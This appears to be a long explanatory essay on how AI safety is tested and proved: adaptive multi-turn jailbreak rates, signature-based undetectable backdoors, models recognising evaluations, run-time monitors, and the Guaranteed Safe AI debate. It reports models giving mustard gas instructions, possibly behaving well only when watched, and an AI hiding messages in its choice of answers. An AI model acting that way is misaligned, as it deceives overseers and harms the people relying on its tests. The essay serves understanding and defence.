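Even a good test set reflects the uses its writers had in mind. Deployers then connect the model to new tools, and users find new uses for it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI noted that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that such use had not been a primary focus of its safety work.

A model's safety training can fail when the model is used in a new way. When Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 operate a computer through its graphical interface in pilot tests, the model helped with kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text conversations. For example, it entered detailed instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*. Its predecessor gave similar results in the same environment. *MLLMs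 Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) finds that models that process images as well as text also fail to refuse harmful requests more often when they use tools, across prompts of different lengths and formats.

Test questions can also leak into training data, and a model may then score well because it has seen them before. Business Standard reports that this was one of the problems Anthropic raised in November 2026. Another was that models can find a shortcut to a passing grade without behaving in the intended way. New questions help with both problems but make this year's scores harder to compare with last year's.

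Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of how likely a model is to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from what the model can do. Anthropic uses these evaluations to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards, and it warns that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that the company found results can change when the answer options are reordered or when multiple-choice questions are replaced with open ones.

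Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of what a single-prompt test misses. A user seems to want help finding a partner for a recently widowed relative. Each question might look harmless, but over the whole conversation the user is preparing a romance scam. Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's replies. The tested model fails if any reply is inappropriate.

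Longer tests are also useful even when nobody is trying to manipulate the model, because each additional reply is another chance for something to go wrong. If each reply has a 2 percent chance of being unacceptable, and the replies are independent, a conversation with ten replies has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one unacceptable reply. A developer who reports the 2 percent figure is right about single replies, but the figure understates how often a whole conversation will include a bad one.

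Counting refusals is a poor measure too. A model that refuses every question about suicide would get a perfect score for refusals and leave a person in crisis without help. Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals alongside harmful answers. When Anthropic tested longer conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86 percent of scenarios and the older Opus 4.1 in 56 percent. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 longer conversations with leading models. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that the models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly, but that most would still help with tasks such as writing a farewell note, even when the user's distress should have been apparent.

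These simulations found problems that a count of refusals would miss, but that doesn't mean they predict how often real people will run into them. Bean and colleagues' simulated patients were too competent and too much alike. A newer model may be better at acting confused, but someone would have to check that against real users. Simulated users are probably more useful for finding failures than for estimating failure rates.

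### Attackers search for failures

Attackers pose a different problem from changes in ordinary use. Suppose one input in a billion makes a model do something dangerous. A million random test inputs would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of including one. If real users also chose inputs at random, the tests would be a fair guide, because hardly anyone would trigger the failure.

Attackers choose their inputs deliberately and learn from failed attempts. A lock with ten dials of ten digits has ten billion combinations, so a thief who guesses at random would probably need billions of tries. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, the thief needs at most 100. A model's partial answers can give an attacker similar hints. Once one person finds an input that works, others can copy it, so the failure rate in use could rise suddenly even though the model has not changed.

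Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from five developers. They compared about 30,000 single prompts with nearly 7,000 attacks within longer conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which has a commercial interest in AI security, but they tested all five developers' models in the same way.

Most of the models did worse against the adaptive attacker, some far worse. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18 percent of the time with single prompts and 73 percent in conversations. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rose from a few percent to nearly 25 percent. Anthropic's models had the best single-prompt results, also a few percent, but their rates rose to between 11 and 16 percent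 in conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest rate in conversations, about 8 percent, but a buyer who ranked the models by single-prompt scores would have overlooked it because it did relatively badly on those.

The rate also depended on the model's settings. The highest rate in conversations was 88 percent, for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. Turning that mode on cut the rate roughly in half. This is the effect of S in Vishwarupe and colleagues' formula, and testing only one setting would not have shown it.

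Adaptive attacks are a better test than a fixed list of prompts, but they can prove only that a model has weaknesses. An 8 percent success rate is what these attackers achieved with the time and methods they had, and a more skilled or patient attacker might do better. Developers can repeat the test with stronger attackers, but the results still won't establish an upper limit on what any attacker could do.

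*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, shows how serious this limit can be in theory. In its scenario, a dishonest company trains a model for a client and hides a backdoor in it. The backdoor lets the company get the output it wants by slightly changing any input. One way to build such a backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that anybody can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature. If it finds one, it gives the output the company wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the unaltered model.

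A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the two models differ. Cryptographers believe nobody can do this in a practical amount of time, so no practical number of test queries would reveal the backdoor. Someone inspecting the model's internals might notice the part that checks signatures. But for some simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues construct backdoors that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, stay hidden even from an inspector who has the whole network and its training data.

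The result requires a dishonest developer, and it doesn't show that ordinary training creates anything similar. It is also consistent with the statistics of testing, since the backdoored model fails on ordinary inputs at practically the same rate as the model without the backdoor. But tests that find no failures can't rule out the existence of a dangerous input. A hospital that buys a model from a company it doesn't know needs other protection, such as evidence of who trained the model and how. The hospital's cap on doses would still apply.

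### Models may recognise that they are being tested

Evaluation awareness is a problem even if the test questions are typical of real use, because a model might behave well only when it believes somebody is checking.

By 2025, models could recognise many tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked models to tell tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. These scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked, not how often it thinks about being tested during a task.

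Anthropic has tried to measure how often its 2026 models act differently because they internally treat a situation as a test. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews transcripts from automated tests of behaviour, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. Citing Anthropic's documentation, cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 32 percent of transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2.

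Those figures are high, but they don't measure how often the model hid bad behaviour. The affected choice might be harmless, and Anthropic allows its models to mention that they suspect a test. It asks them to behave the same way whether or not they do, which cheema calls evaluation invariance. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often awareness occurs but offers little or no estimate of how much it changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount the good results.

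Suppose a model recognises 43 percent of its tests, regardless of what they are about, and never misbehaves in those. After n clean tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is then about 5.3/n instead of 3/n. A grader that misses some failures weakens the bound in the same way. The developer could make up for this with about 75 percent more tests.

It is probably much too optimistic to assume that a model recognises tests equally often whatever their subject. A test of whether a model would sabotage its developer's work looks more like a test than a request for a recipe does. If the model recognised every test of sabotage, a clean record on those tests would be almost no evidence of how it would behave in real use, however many tests there were. The overall share of tests recognised wouldn't reveal this problem, so developers should report the share separately for each kind of misbehaviour.

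Developers acknowledge some of this uncertainty. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic also judged that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk, but was only "moderately confident". That judgement depends on how reliably its tests would have exposed such a tendency. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues that the evidence for this reliability isn't strong. That evidence comes partly from tests of what models can do and partly from auditing games, in which researchers look for a flaw that others have deliberately trained into a model.

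Test results are still useful. A failure is valid evidence even if the model may have suspected a test, because it shows that the model can misbehave. Developers can also make tests harder for models to recognise. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), an update to a free tool for automated behaviour tests, added 70 new scenarios and measures to make its scenarios more realistic. OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations looks even less artificial, at least for ordinary chat. More realistic tests haven't removed the problem, though, since all four of Anthropic's figures come from models released after *Petri 2.0*.

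Internal measurements help because they don't rely on the model to report that it suspects a test. They would be more useful if developers compared the model's behaviour in similar tests that it did and didn't recognise. If the behaviour were the same, the 43 percent figure would matter much less. If it were worse in the unrecognised tests, developers could estimate how much to correct the scores. The comparison depends on the tools for reading the model's internal state, which can also miss cases where the model recognised a test.

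Monitoring a model in real use avoids having to infer its behaviour from test results. The model might still behave well only when its inputs suggest that it is being monitored, and monitoring finds problems only after people have been exposed to them. OpenAI could withdraw its flattering model within days because the behaviour was common enough to notice and most of its effects were probably reversible. The hospital can monitor an assistant in much the same way as long as a nurse checks every dose. If the assistant controlled the insulin pump directly, a patient might fall into a coma before anyone noticed a problem.

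## What would a formal guarantee consist of, and what has been proved so far?

If the hospital connected the assistant directly to the insulin pump, no nurse would be there to catch a bad dose, so the hospital would want strong evidence beforehand that bad doses are impossible or extremely unlikely. In Guaranteed Safe AI, the framework Dalrymple and colleagues set out, a developer who offers a guarantee must supply a specification, a world model and a verifier. The verifier is whatever method shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

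Dalrymple and colleagues argue against relying on tests alone for high-risk systems, partly because conditions change after the tests. For instance, once other drivers are used to self-driving cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and a record of a million clean test miles would no longer apply. Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to cause many such changes itself, so they would assume from the start that conditions will shift. An engineer with a world model can at least write down which conditions the result depends on and check later whether they still hold.

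Testers can sometimes reach lower failure rates by combining components. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. But two neural networks trained on similar images may well miss the same people, and it takes theory or a lot of data to show that they don't.

Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to under 0.4 percent per decade. This is good evidence that theory is valuable, but weaker evidence that AI developers can soon have a comparable theory, since a steel beam is much simpler than a language model or the people who use it.

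### The three components

A complete specification would state everything people might want in every situation. Engineers today fall far short of this and can specify exactly only a few limited properties. They often find it easier to specify a whole system than one of its parts. For instance, a collision is easy to define, but nobody can define exactly which camera images show a pedestrian.

If the real goal is hard to define, engineers may specify something measurable instead. For example, a pump controller might have to keep the glucose sensor's reading within a certain range. The reading is usually a good guide to the patient's condition, but a controller that is very good at keeping it in range could find ways to do so that don't help the patient. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore think that more capable systems need more accurate specifications.

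World models also vary in quality. A developer could train a simulator on data without understanding how it works, have experts audit a model of causes and effects, or try to derive a model from the laws of physics. People are the hardest thing to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. The pump's world model could allow for the patient eating anything from nothing to a large meal at any time. Covering all these cases makes the model easier to trust, but the controller has to be more cautious because it must be safe even for a patient who skips dinner.

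They rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Improvised tests are near the bottom, automated searches for failures are in the middle, and a sound bound on the probability of failure is at level 9. Level 10 adds a proof short enough for a person to read and check. Their definition of a guarantee admits some estimates that only converge on a bound, but they write that strong guarantees need at least level 8, where the engineers know how far off the estimate could be when they stop running the verifier. The stricter standard seems right for a deployer, because a deployer always has to stop at some point.

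A program of a few hundred lines can check a proof, even one that took enormous effort to find. So developers could have a powerful AI system they don't trust search for proofs, and accept only those that pass the checker.

### A car and a wall

Suppose a driverless car is heading for a wall. The specification is that the car never touches the wall. The world model is that after the computer decides to brake, the car continues at its current speed *v* for *τ* seconds, then decelerates at a rate of at least *a* m/s² until it stops.

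The car covers vτ metres during the delay and at most v²/(2a) metres while braking. If the wall is d metres away, the car stops in time as long as vτ + v²/(2a) < d. Solving for v gives the safe speed:

v < √(a²τ² + 2ad) − aτ

If a car is 50 metres from a wall, starts braking after a half-second delay and slows at 8 metres per second squared, which is realistic for good tyres on a dry road, its maximum safe speed is about 24.6 metres per second, or 88 kilometres per hour. The verifier is a few lines of algebra, and the result covers every speed below the limit, including speeds nobody has tried.

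The result depends mostly on the assumption about braking. If the delay doubles to a full second, the safe speed falls only to 77 kilometres per hour. If the road is slippery and the brakes slow the car by only 2 metres per second squared instead of 8, the safe speed falls to 47. A car that approaches at 88 on that road will hit the wall at about 76, even though the algebra is correct.

Suppose the engineers can't promise good grip every time but can show that it falls short on at most one approach in 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues give the general rule. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, the system meets its specification throughout with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. That gives at least a 90 percent chance of no collision over 1,000 approaches, but the lower bound falls to 37 percent over 10,000.

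The figure of one in 10,000 also needs evidence. If it comes from measuring the grip on randomly chosen roads, the engineers need about 30,000 good measurements in a row to have 95 percent confidence in it. So even with the proof, the engineers still have to test, but they measure brakes and roads instead of watching the software drive. Those measurements remain valid when the developer replaces the software, provided the new software obeys the same speed limit.

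### How to prove something about a neural network

The car's speed limit is one formula, while a neural network is a much longer calculation made up of many simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by parameters, which are numbers set during training, and adds up the results. In a common design, the neuron then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Engineers know every parameter, so they can in principle treat a claim about the network as a mathematical problem.

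Verification is difficult because there are so many cases to check. Each neuron is either on (its sum is positive) or off. Once we fix which neurons are on, the whole network reduces to a linear formula that standard methods can check quickly. But a network with 300 neurons has 2^300 combinations of on and off, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that this exponential growth limited early verifiers to very small networks.

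*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method that could verify networks about ten times larger than earlier methods could. It solves the linear part of the problem first and splits a neuron into its two cases only when it has to. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), Reluplex can often safely ignore many neurons. The Reluplex method is sound and complete, meaning it never certifies a false claim and always reaches an answer given enough time.

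The first important application was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses 45 networks, each with 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Each network takes five numbers describing the two aircraft, such as their speeds and the distance between them, and scores five possible instructions. One property the researchers checked is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the unmanned one, the network never gives its best score to "clear of conflict", the instruction to do nothing.

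Checking four of these ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each makes 186 problems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the original checks took from seconds to days, and that some never finished. The competition now allows under two minutes for each problem.

The ACAS Xu proofs cover every input in the ranges they describe, which no amount of testing could do. But they concern only the network's advice, not whether the aircraft will avoid a collision. Proving that they will would also require a world model of how both aircraft move after the advice, just as the car's safe speed depended on its brakes.

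Most verifiers now combine case splitting with bound propagation, which works out the range of values each neuron can take. Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and two neurons. The first computes x − 0.5 and the second computes 0.5 − x, and each passes on its result only if it is positive. The output is the sum of the two. Suppose the engineers want to prove that the output never exceeds 0.6.

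Each neuron passes on a value between 0 and 0.5, so bound propagation shows only that the output is at most 1. That bound is too loose because it ignores that both neurons can't be on at once. The verifier can fix this with one split, at x = 0.5. If x is at least 0.5, the second neuron is off and the output is at most 0.5. If x is below 0.5, the first neuron is off and the output is also at most 0.5. In a large network, good bounds can show that many neurons are always on or always off, so the verifier never has to split them. The best tools track linear formulas instead of plain ranges, because the formulas preserve some of the connections between neurons.

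### What the verifiers can handle

Seven tools completed the 2025 competition, which had 25 sets of problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 problems in the main track, proving that the property held in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in the other 1,082. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

The tool that came last, SobolBox, tests properties rather than proving them. It samples inputs, searches around the most extreme results, and labels a property safe if it finds no violation. The organisers counted 55 of its results as incorrect or lacking a required counterexample. When they also accepted counterexamples that missed a violation by up to one part in a million, the count rose to 437. Most of the extra cases were so marginal that rounding could decide them, but one would expect sampling to fail in marginal cases.

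Real verifiers can be wrong too. NeuralSAT, which came second, had 5 such results under the strict rule and 17 under the looser one. Kaulen and colleagues also found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one kind of hardware but not another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. The competition includes a set of problems with hidden counterexamples to catch verifiers that certify false claims. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that another program can check.

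The networks in the competition ranged from 275 parameters to 138 million. Size overstates the difficulty of verifying the largest one, because some of its problems allowed only a single pixel of an image to change. The competition's vision transformers are more relevant to language models, which use a similar design. They had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because the researchers who supplied them made them small enough to verify. They classified about 60 percent of unaltered images correctly. The verifier had to show that changing the pixel values by up to 1/255 would not alter the answer.

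Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, but OpenAI's GPT-3 already had 175 billion parameters in 2020. That is more than a thousand times as many as the largest network in the competition and over two million times as many as the transformers. The tools improve from year to year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) lists properties of the same transformers that one tool settled in about a second and most of the others did not settle. Network size is only part of the problem, because several of these properties cover very small changes. In one set of problems, the tools check whether a robot still recognises an object when its camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre.

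A few of the problems concern outcomes. In one set, the network controls a simple machine, and the problem includes a model of how the machine moves. The verifier must show that if the machine starts in a safe state, it stays in safe states, across the whole range of states and not just near a few examples. These systems have two to six state variables, and their networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. This is the closest existing work to what the insulin pump would need, but a patient's body has more than six relevant variables, and nobody knows the equations exactly.

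### Certificates for larger image classifiers

Randomised smoothing gives up some certainty in return for working on networks of any size. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and gives the most common answer. When somebody alters the image, this answer changes more slowly than the network's own answer, and the maths limits how quickly it can change.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and suppose that the most common answer has probability p, which is more than one half. If an attacker shifts the image by a distance r, the noisy copies shift too, but the new cloud of copies overlaps with the old one. In the worst case, the probability of the original answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stays above one half as long as r is below the certified radius:

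R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

If σ is 0.25 and p is 97.7 percent, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2 and the radius is 0.5. No change smaller than this radius can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses.

The system has to estimate p by sampling, so the certificate comes with a confidence level. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, p is at least 0.9931 with 99.9 percent confidence, which gives a radius of about 0.62. If 100,000 copies all receive the same answer, the radius grows only to about 0.95. The result therefore combines proof and testing, because the formula holds for every possible attack within the radius, but the value of p used in it comes from a sample.

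Researchers measure success by certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a given radius. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the formula in 2019. Their classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, correctly classified about 67 percent of unaltered images, and its certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 49 percent. By 2022, Carlini and colleagues had raised certified accuracy at that radius to 71 percent and accuracy on unaltered images to about 83 percent.

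That is a lot of progress, but the radius is small. It measures the total change across the image, with brightness running from 0 to 1. A typical ImageNet input has about 150,000 values, so an attacker who changed them all equally could change each by only about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step an ordinary image file can store. A sticker on a road sign changes the image far more than the radius allows. Certified accuracy also doesn't measure performance on new kinds of image, since the test images come from the same collection as the training images.

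### Attempts to certify language models

Text is harder to certify than images because a small change to a sentence can reverse its meaning, and very different sentences can mean the same thing. Attempts so far have taken different approaches to this problem, and each leaves out something a deployer would want.

One of the 2025 competition's problem sets contains sentences that ask a chatbot whether it is a robot, along with medical questions. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers then generate rewordings of the sentence, draw the smallest box that contains the numbers for all of them, and use the verifier to try to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box correctly. A successful proof gives certainty rather than a statistical confidence level. But the network has only 128 neurons in its main layer, and the proof doesn't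 cover the language model that produced the numbers. A new rewording could also fall outside the box.

*Shh, Don't Say That!* (Emde et al., 2025) takes the opposite approach and covers every possible prompt. Suppose a company wants its tax assistant to talk only about tax. It trains a second, smaller model G on tax texts alone, so G assigns a very low probability to any text about something else. The main model proposes an answer y, and the system accepts it only if the main model's probability of producing y is at most c times G's. If the system makes at most T attempts, the probability that it outputs y is at most T × c × G(y). The prompt doesn't appear in this bound, so no attacker can raise it by rewording the request.

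This guarantee holds for a large language model without any analysis of the model's internals, but it only bounds the probability of one exact text. If G gives a certain recipe for explosives a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ and c is 10¹⁵, a single attempt produces that recipe with a probability of at most 10⁻²⁵. But there are many ways to write the recipe. If their combined probability under G is one in a billion, the bound for all of them together is far above 1 and therefore useless. A smaller c tightens the bound but makes the system reject more good answers.

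Other certificates for language models are confidence bounds. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, define probability distributions over whole conversations, sample from them, and calculate a range for the probability of a catastrophic answer. For the worst model they tested, the certified lower limit was as high as 70 percent. This is strong evidence that the model is unsafe, but a low upper limit would be weaker evidence of safety because it would hold only for the chosen distribution, and attackers would choose their own. Despite the word "certify", this is the same kind of inference as the one drawn from the hospital's 3,000 clean cases. Nobody has yet proved that a general-purpose language model will never give harmful advice.

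### Monitors: a small proof around a large system

A run-time monitor, such as the hospital's cap on doses, avoids much of this difficulty because the proof doesn't have to cover the neural network. If a neural network of any size drives the car towards the wall, a simple program measures the speed and the distance many times a second and brakes as soon as the speed reaches the safe limit.

The limit has to allow for the car accelerating until the brakes take effect, which is the worst thing the network could do in that time. If the car can gain 3 metres per second of speed every second, it could be going 1.5 metres per second faster after the half-second delay. The safe speed at 50 metres then falls from 88 to 83 kilometres per hour. With that correction, the proof holds whether the network works well, is broken or has been tampered with, so long as the network can't disable the monitor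 or the brakes.

Monitors work well when engineers can describe the danger in terms of something the monitor can measure in time, and when a safe action is always available. The car meets both conditions, since distance and speed are easy to measure and a car stopped in front of a wall is safe.

Stopping dead on a motorway may be the most dangerous thing a car can do, so Dalrymple and colleagues want such systems to have a trustworthy backup controller that can bring the car to a safe state, perhaps by steering it to the hard shoulder. The backup would follow fewer safety rules than the main controller and rely on weaker assumptions about its surroundings. They also want the monitor to check for signs that the world model is wrong. That might mean comparing how much the car slows during ordinary braking with the model's prediction, and lowering the speed limit if the road is slippery. A deployer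 can also approve the system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or switch to a safe mode.

The insulin pump only partly meets the conditions. The monitor can read the patient's glucose and stop the pump if the level falls too low. But insulin keeps working for hours after delivery, so a monitor that waits for a low reading acts too late. It needs a model of how much further glucose will fall, which varies from patient to patient. The pump also can't safely stay off for long, because some patients become dangerously ill within hours without insulin. The hospital could prove that the pump never exceeds a set total dose in any four hours, but that guarantee would have the same weakness as the cap on the nurse's screen.

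A chatbot can nearly always decline to answer, although declining isn't safe for every user. But whether an answer is harmful can depend on who reads it and what they do next, which no simple program can measure. Developers often use a second neural network to look for harmful answers. This may help a great deal, but no one has proved that the second network identifies them reliably, so engineers can prove at most that the system blocks whatever that network flags.

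AI agents that act through software fall in between. A simple program can enforce rules such as never paying out more than £100 a day, never deleting a backup, or never connecting to a computer that isn't on a list. It is worth proving that the program enforces these rules, because they limit the damage from any mistake, including mistakes nobody has thought of. The rules don't help much against an agent that causes harm without breaking them, such as by sending a customer false information from an approved account.

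### The British programme for guarantees

The largest public attempt to put the framework into practice is a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK research funder. The programme has £59 million in funding, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple, one of the framework's two lead authors, was the programme's first director.

The programme's original plan, from early 2024, was to show that leading AI systems could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the plan was also meant to persuade people that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper". One part of the programme would build tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs. A second would develop AI that could use the tools, and a third would apply the tools to physical systems such as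 energy grids.

ARIA has since changed much of this plan. It intended to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation for the second part. ARIA (2025) asked for proposals by 1 October 2025, for work from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027. It then cancelled the competition and redirected the money to the tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he thought it more likely than not that no team would qualify. General AI models were also improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway.

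ARIA also moved the programme's main focus to cybersecurity. It dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems, although existing projects could finish. It had hoped to offer guaranteed systems as a safer alternative to releasing powerful AI for general use, but it now accepts that such AI is becoming openly available regardless. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In her revised plan of May 2026, Ammann concedes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, mainly by having AI agents write software together with proofs that it is correct.

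An earlier American military research programme, HACMS, is a good precedent for this. Its software components with formal proofs withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Writing such proofs by hand takes a lot of work, and the amount has grown quickly with the size of the software. Ammann is betting that AI can now do most of it. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

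ARIA says it changed direction mainly because AI is progressing so quickly, and the change doesn't show that guarantees for AI systems are impossible. Ammann still hopes to certify automated systems made up of a main controller, a monitor and a backup. But most of the new work aims to prove things about what an AI produces rather than about the AI itself. If an AI writes a firewall and a proof that it blocks forbidden traffic, a small checker can confirm the proof regardless of whether the AI was honest or competent. This works for software because people can often specify exactly what a program should do. It wouldn't help the hospital directly, since an insulin dose doesn't come with a proof that it suits the patient.

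The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions behind them, which no checker can confirm. The programme therefore funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and cases missing from a specification.

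## What does a proof leave open?

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI mostly accept that a checked proof is correct, but they doubt the specifications and world models behind it. How much these doubts matter depends on what an advocate claims. The strong claim is that engineers can prove that a powerful AI system won't cause harm in the world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a claim of this kind in *Provably Safe Systems*, arguing that anyone who wants to be sure an AI never lies, escapes or invents a bioweapon should run only versions proven not to. The modest claim is that engineers can prove selected properties, such as a cap on doses, and that such proofs are worth having.

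### Verified code and a Mars landing

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal verification tool to prove that bugs in the lander's code would not make it fail. This did not guarantee a safe landing, because a short circuit or a faulty transistor could still have wrecked the lander. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate from about 50 percent to about 40.

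Dickson argues that mathematicians prove things about symbols, and the physical world isn't made of symbols. Driverless cars don't come with a proof that they won't crash. Such a proof would be extremely valuable, so he thinks somebody would already have one if it were practical.

Nora Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model must be right but doesn't have to be exact. An engineer who can show that a temperature stays below 50 degrees needn't predict the exact temperature. Ammann wants models that are sound over-approximations, meaning they allow for everything the real system can do and usually some things it can't.

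In an invented example, a patient's blood glucose is 20 millimoles per litre, and the hospital wants a single dose of insulin to bring it to between 4 and 12. Nobody knows exactly how the patient will respond, so the model uses a range in which each unit lowers glucose by 2 to 3. Five units then lower it by 10 to 15, which leaves it between 5 and 10. The proof covers every patient whose response is within the modelled range. But if glucose falls by 3.5 per unit, the same dose takes it down to 2.5, which is dangerously low.

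Over-approximation deals with models that are inexact, but not with models that are wrong. To catch wrong models, Ammann relies on a run-time monitor and a backup controller, as Dalrymple and colleagues do. She also points out that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that in hers they are at least written down. That is a fair defence of a conditional guarantee, but not of an unconditional one. The objection therefore defeats the strong claim if "prove" means leaving no doubt about the outcome. It has little force against the modest claim, because the rover's engineers set out to prove something about code and did.

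Dickson has a related worry that does affect both claims. A buyer has to know that their machine matches the one in the proof and has no hidden backdoors or manufacturing defects, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Ammann would use cryptographic authentication to tie each proof to a particular system, and she accepts that people would also need to trust the hardware. Even the cap on insulin doses depends on the machine matching the proof, but checking which program a computer runs is much easier than finding out how a patient's body responds to insulin.

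### Harm is hard to specify

The hospital can prove that its cap on doses holds, but not that each dose is right, because nobody has exactly defined the right dose for every patient.

Safety is especially hard to specify formally for chatbots. Dickson notes that even a true statement or a genuine photograph can mislead people when presented out of context. Ammann largely concedes the point. She doesn't consider her approach promising for chatbots, because language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety. She recommends it for systems like electrical grids and supply chains.

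In those fields, engineers can specify which states the system must avoid and deal with its performance separately, so they don't have to write down everything people value. If there is a trusted backup controller, the verifier only has to check that the backup could still rescue the system after the next couple of steps, and hand over control if it couldn't. This also answers Dickson's complaint that guarantees would cover only short periods, because a short guarantee may be enough if the system keeps renewing it.

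The two sides have argued most about machines that synthesise DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted proof that these machines can't make anything dangerous. Dickson objects that predicting what a new virus does to people would require simulating a human body for years, and that a sequence could do harm in other ways, for example if someone inserts it into human cells. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) thinks the proposal assumes "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

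Omohundro replies, in a comment on Ammann's post, that he and Tegmark meant a biosafety board, not a machine, to decide which sequences are safe. The board would list the permitted sequences, and engineers would prove that the machine makes nothing else. Ammann suggests a biological test instead. Scientists would compare every protein that a virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and allow the virus only if none of its proteins could help it enter a cell. She acknowledges that this would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

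Omohundro's list is a good example of the modest claim. It replaces the word "harmful" with an exact rule that software can enforce. But the board still has to judge each sequence, researchers have to wait for permission to make new ones, and somebody might join two permitted fragments into a dangerous sequence. Ammann's test comes closer to detecting harm, but it would miss a sequence that codes for a toxin, which can hurt people without any virus entering their cells.

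Harmlessness can be hard to specify even when everything involved is software. Engineers might prove that no incoming message can make a hospital's program reveal patient records. But to prove that the program never crashes anyone else's computer, they would need an exact description of every computer it might contact, including bugs nobody has found yet.

A specification can also leave room for harm in the choice between acceptable answers. Suppose 1,024 delivery schedules all meet the specification. An AI that picks one of them can hide a ten-bit message in its choice, perhaps for another AI to read. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. A commenter on her post asked what fraction of economically valuable work could meet this requirement. Most jobs have many acceptable answers,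 so requiring a unique one would exclude a lot of useful work, though Ammann would also accept a looser limit on how much information the choice can carry.

### Missing measurements

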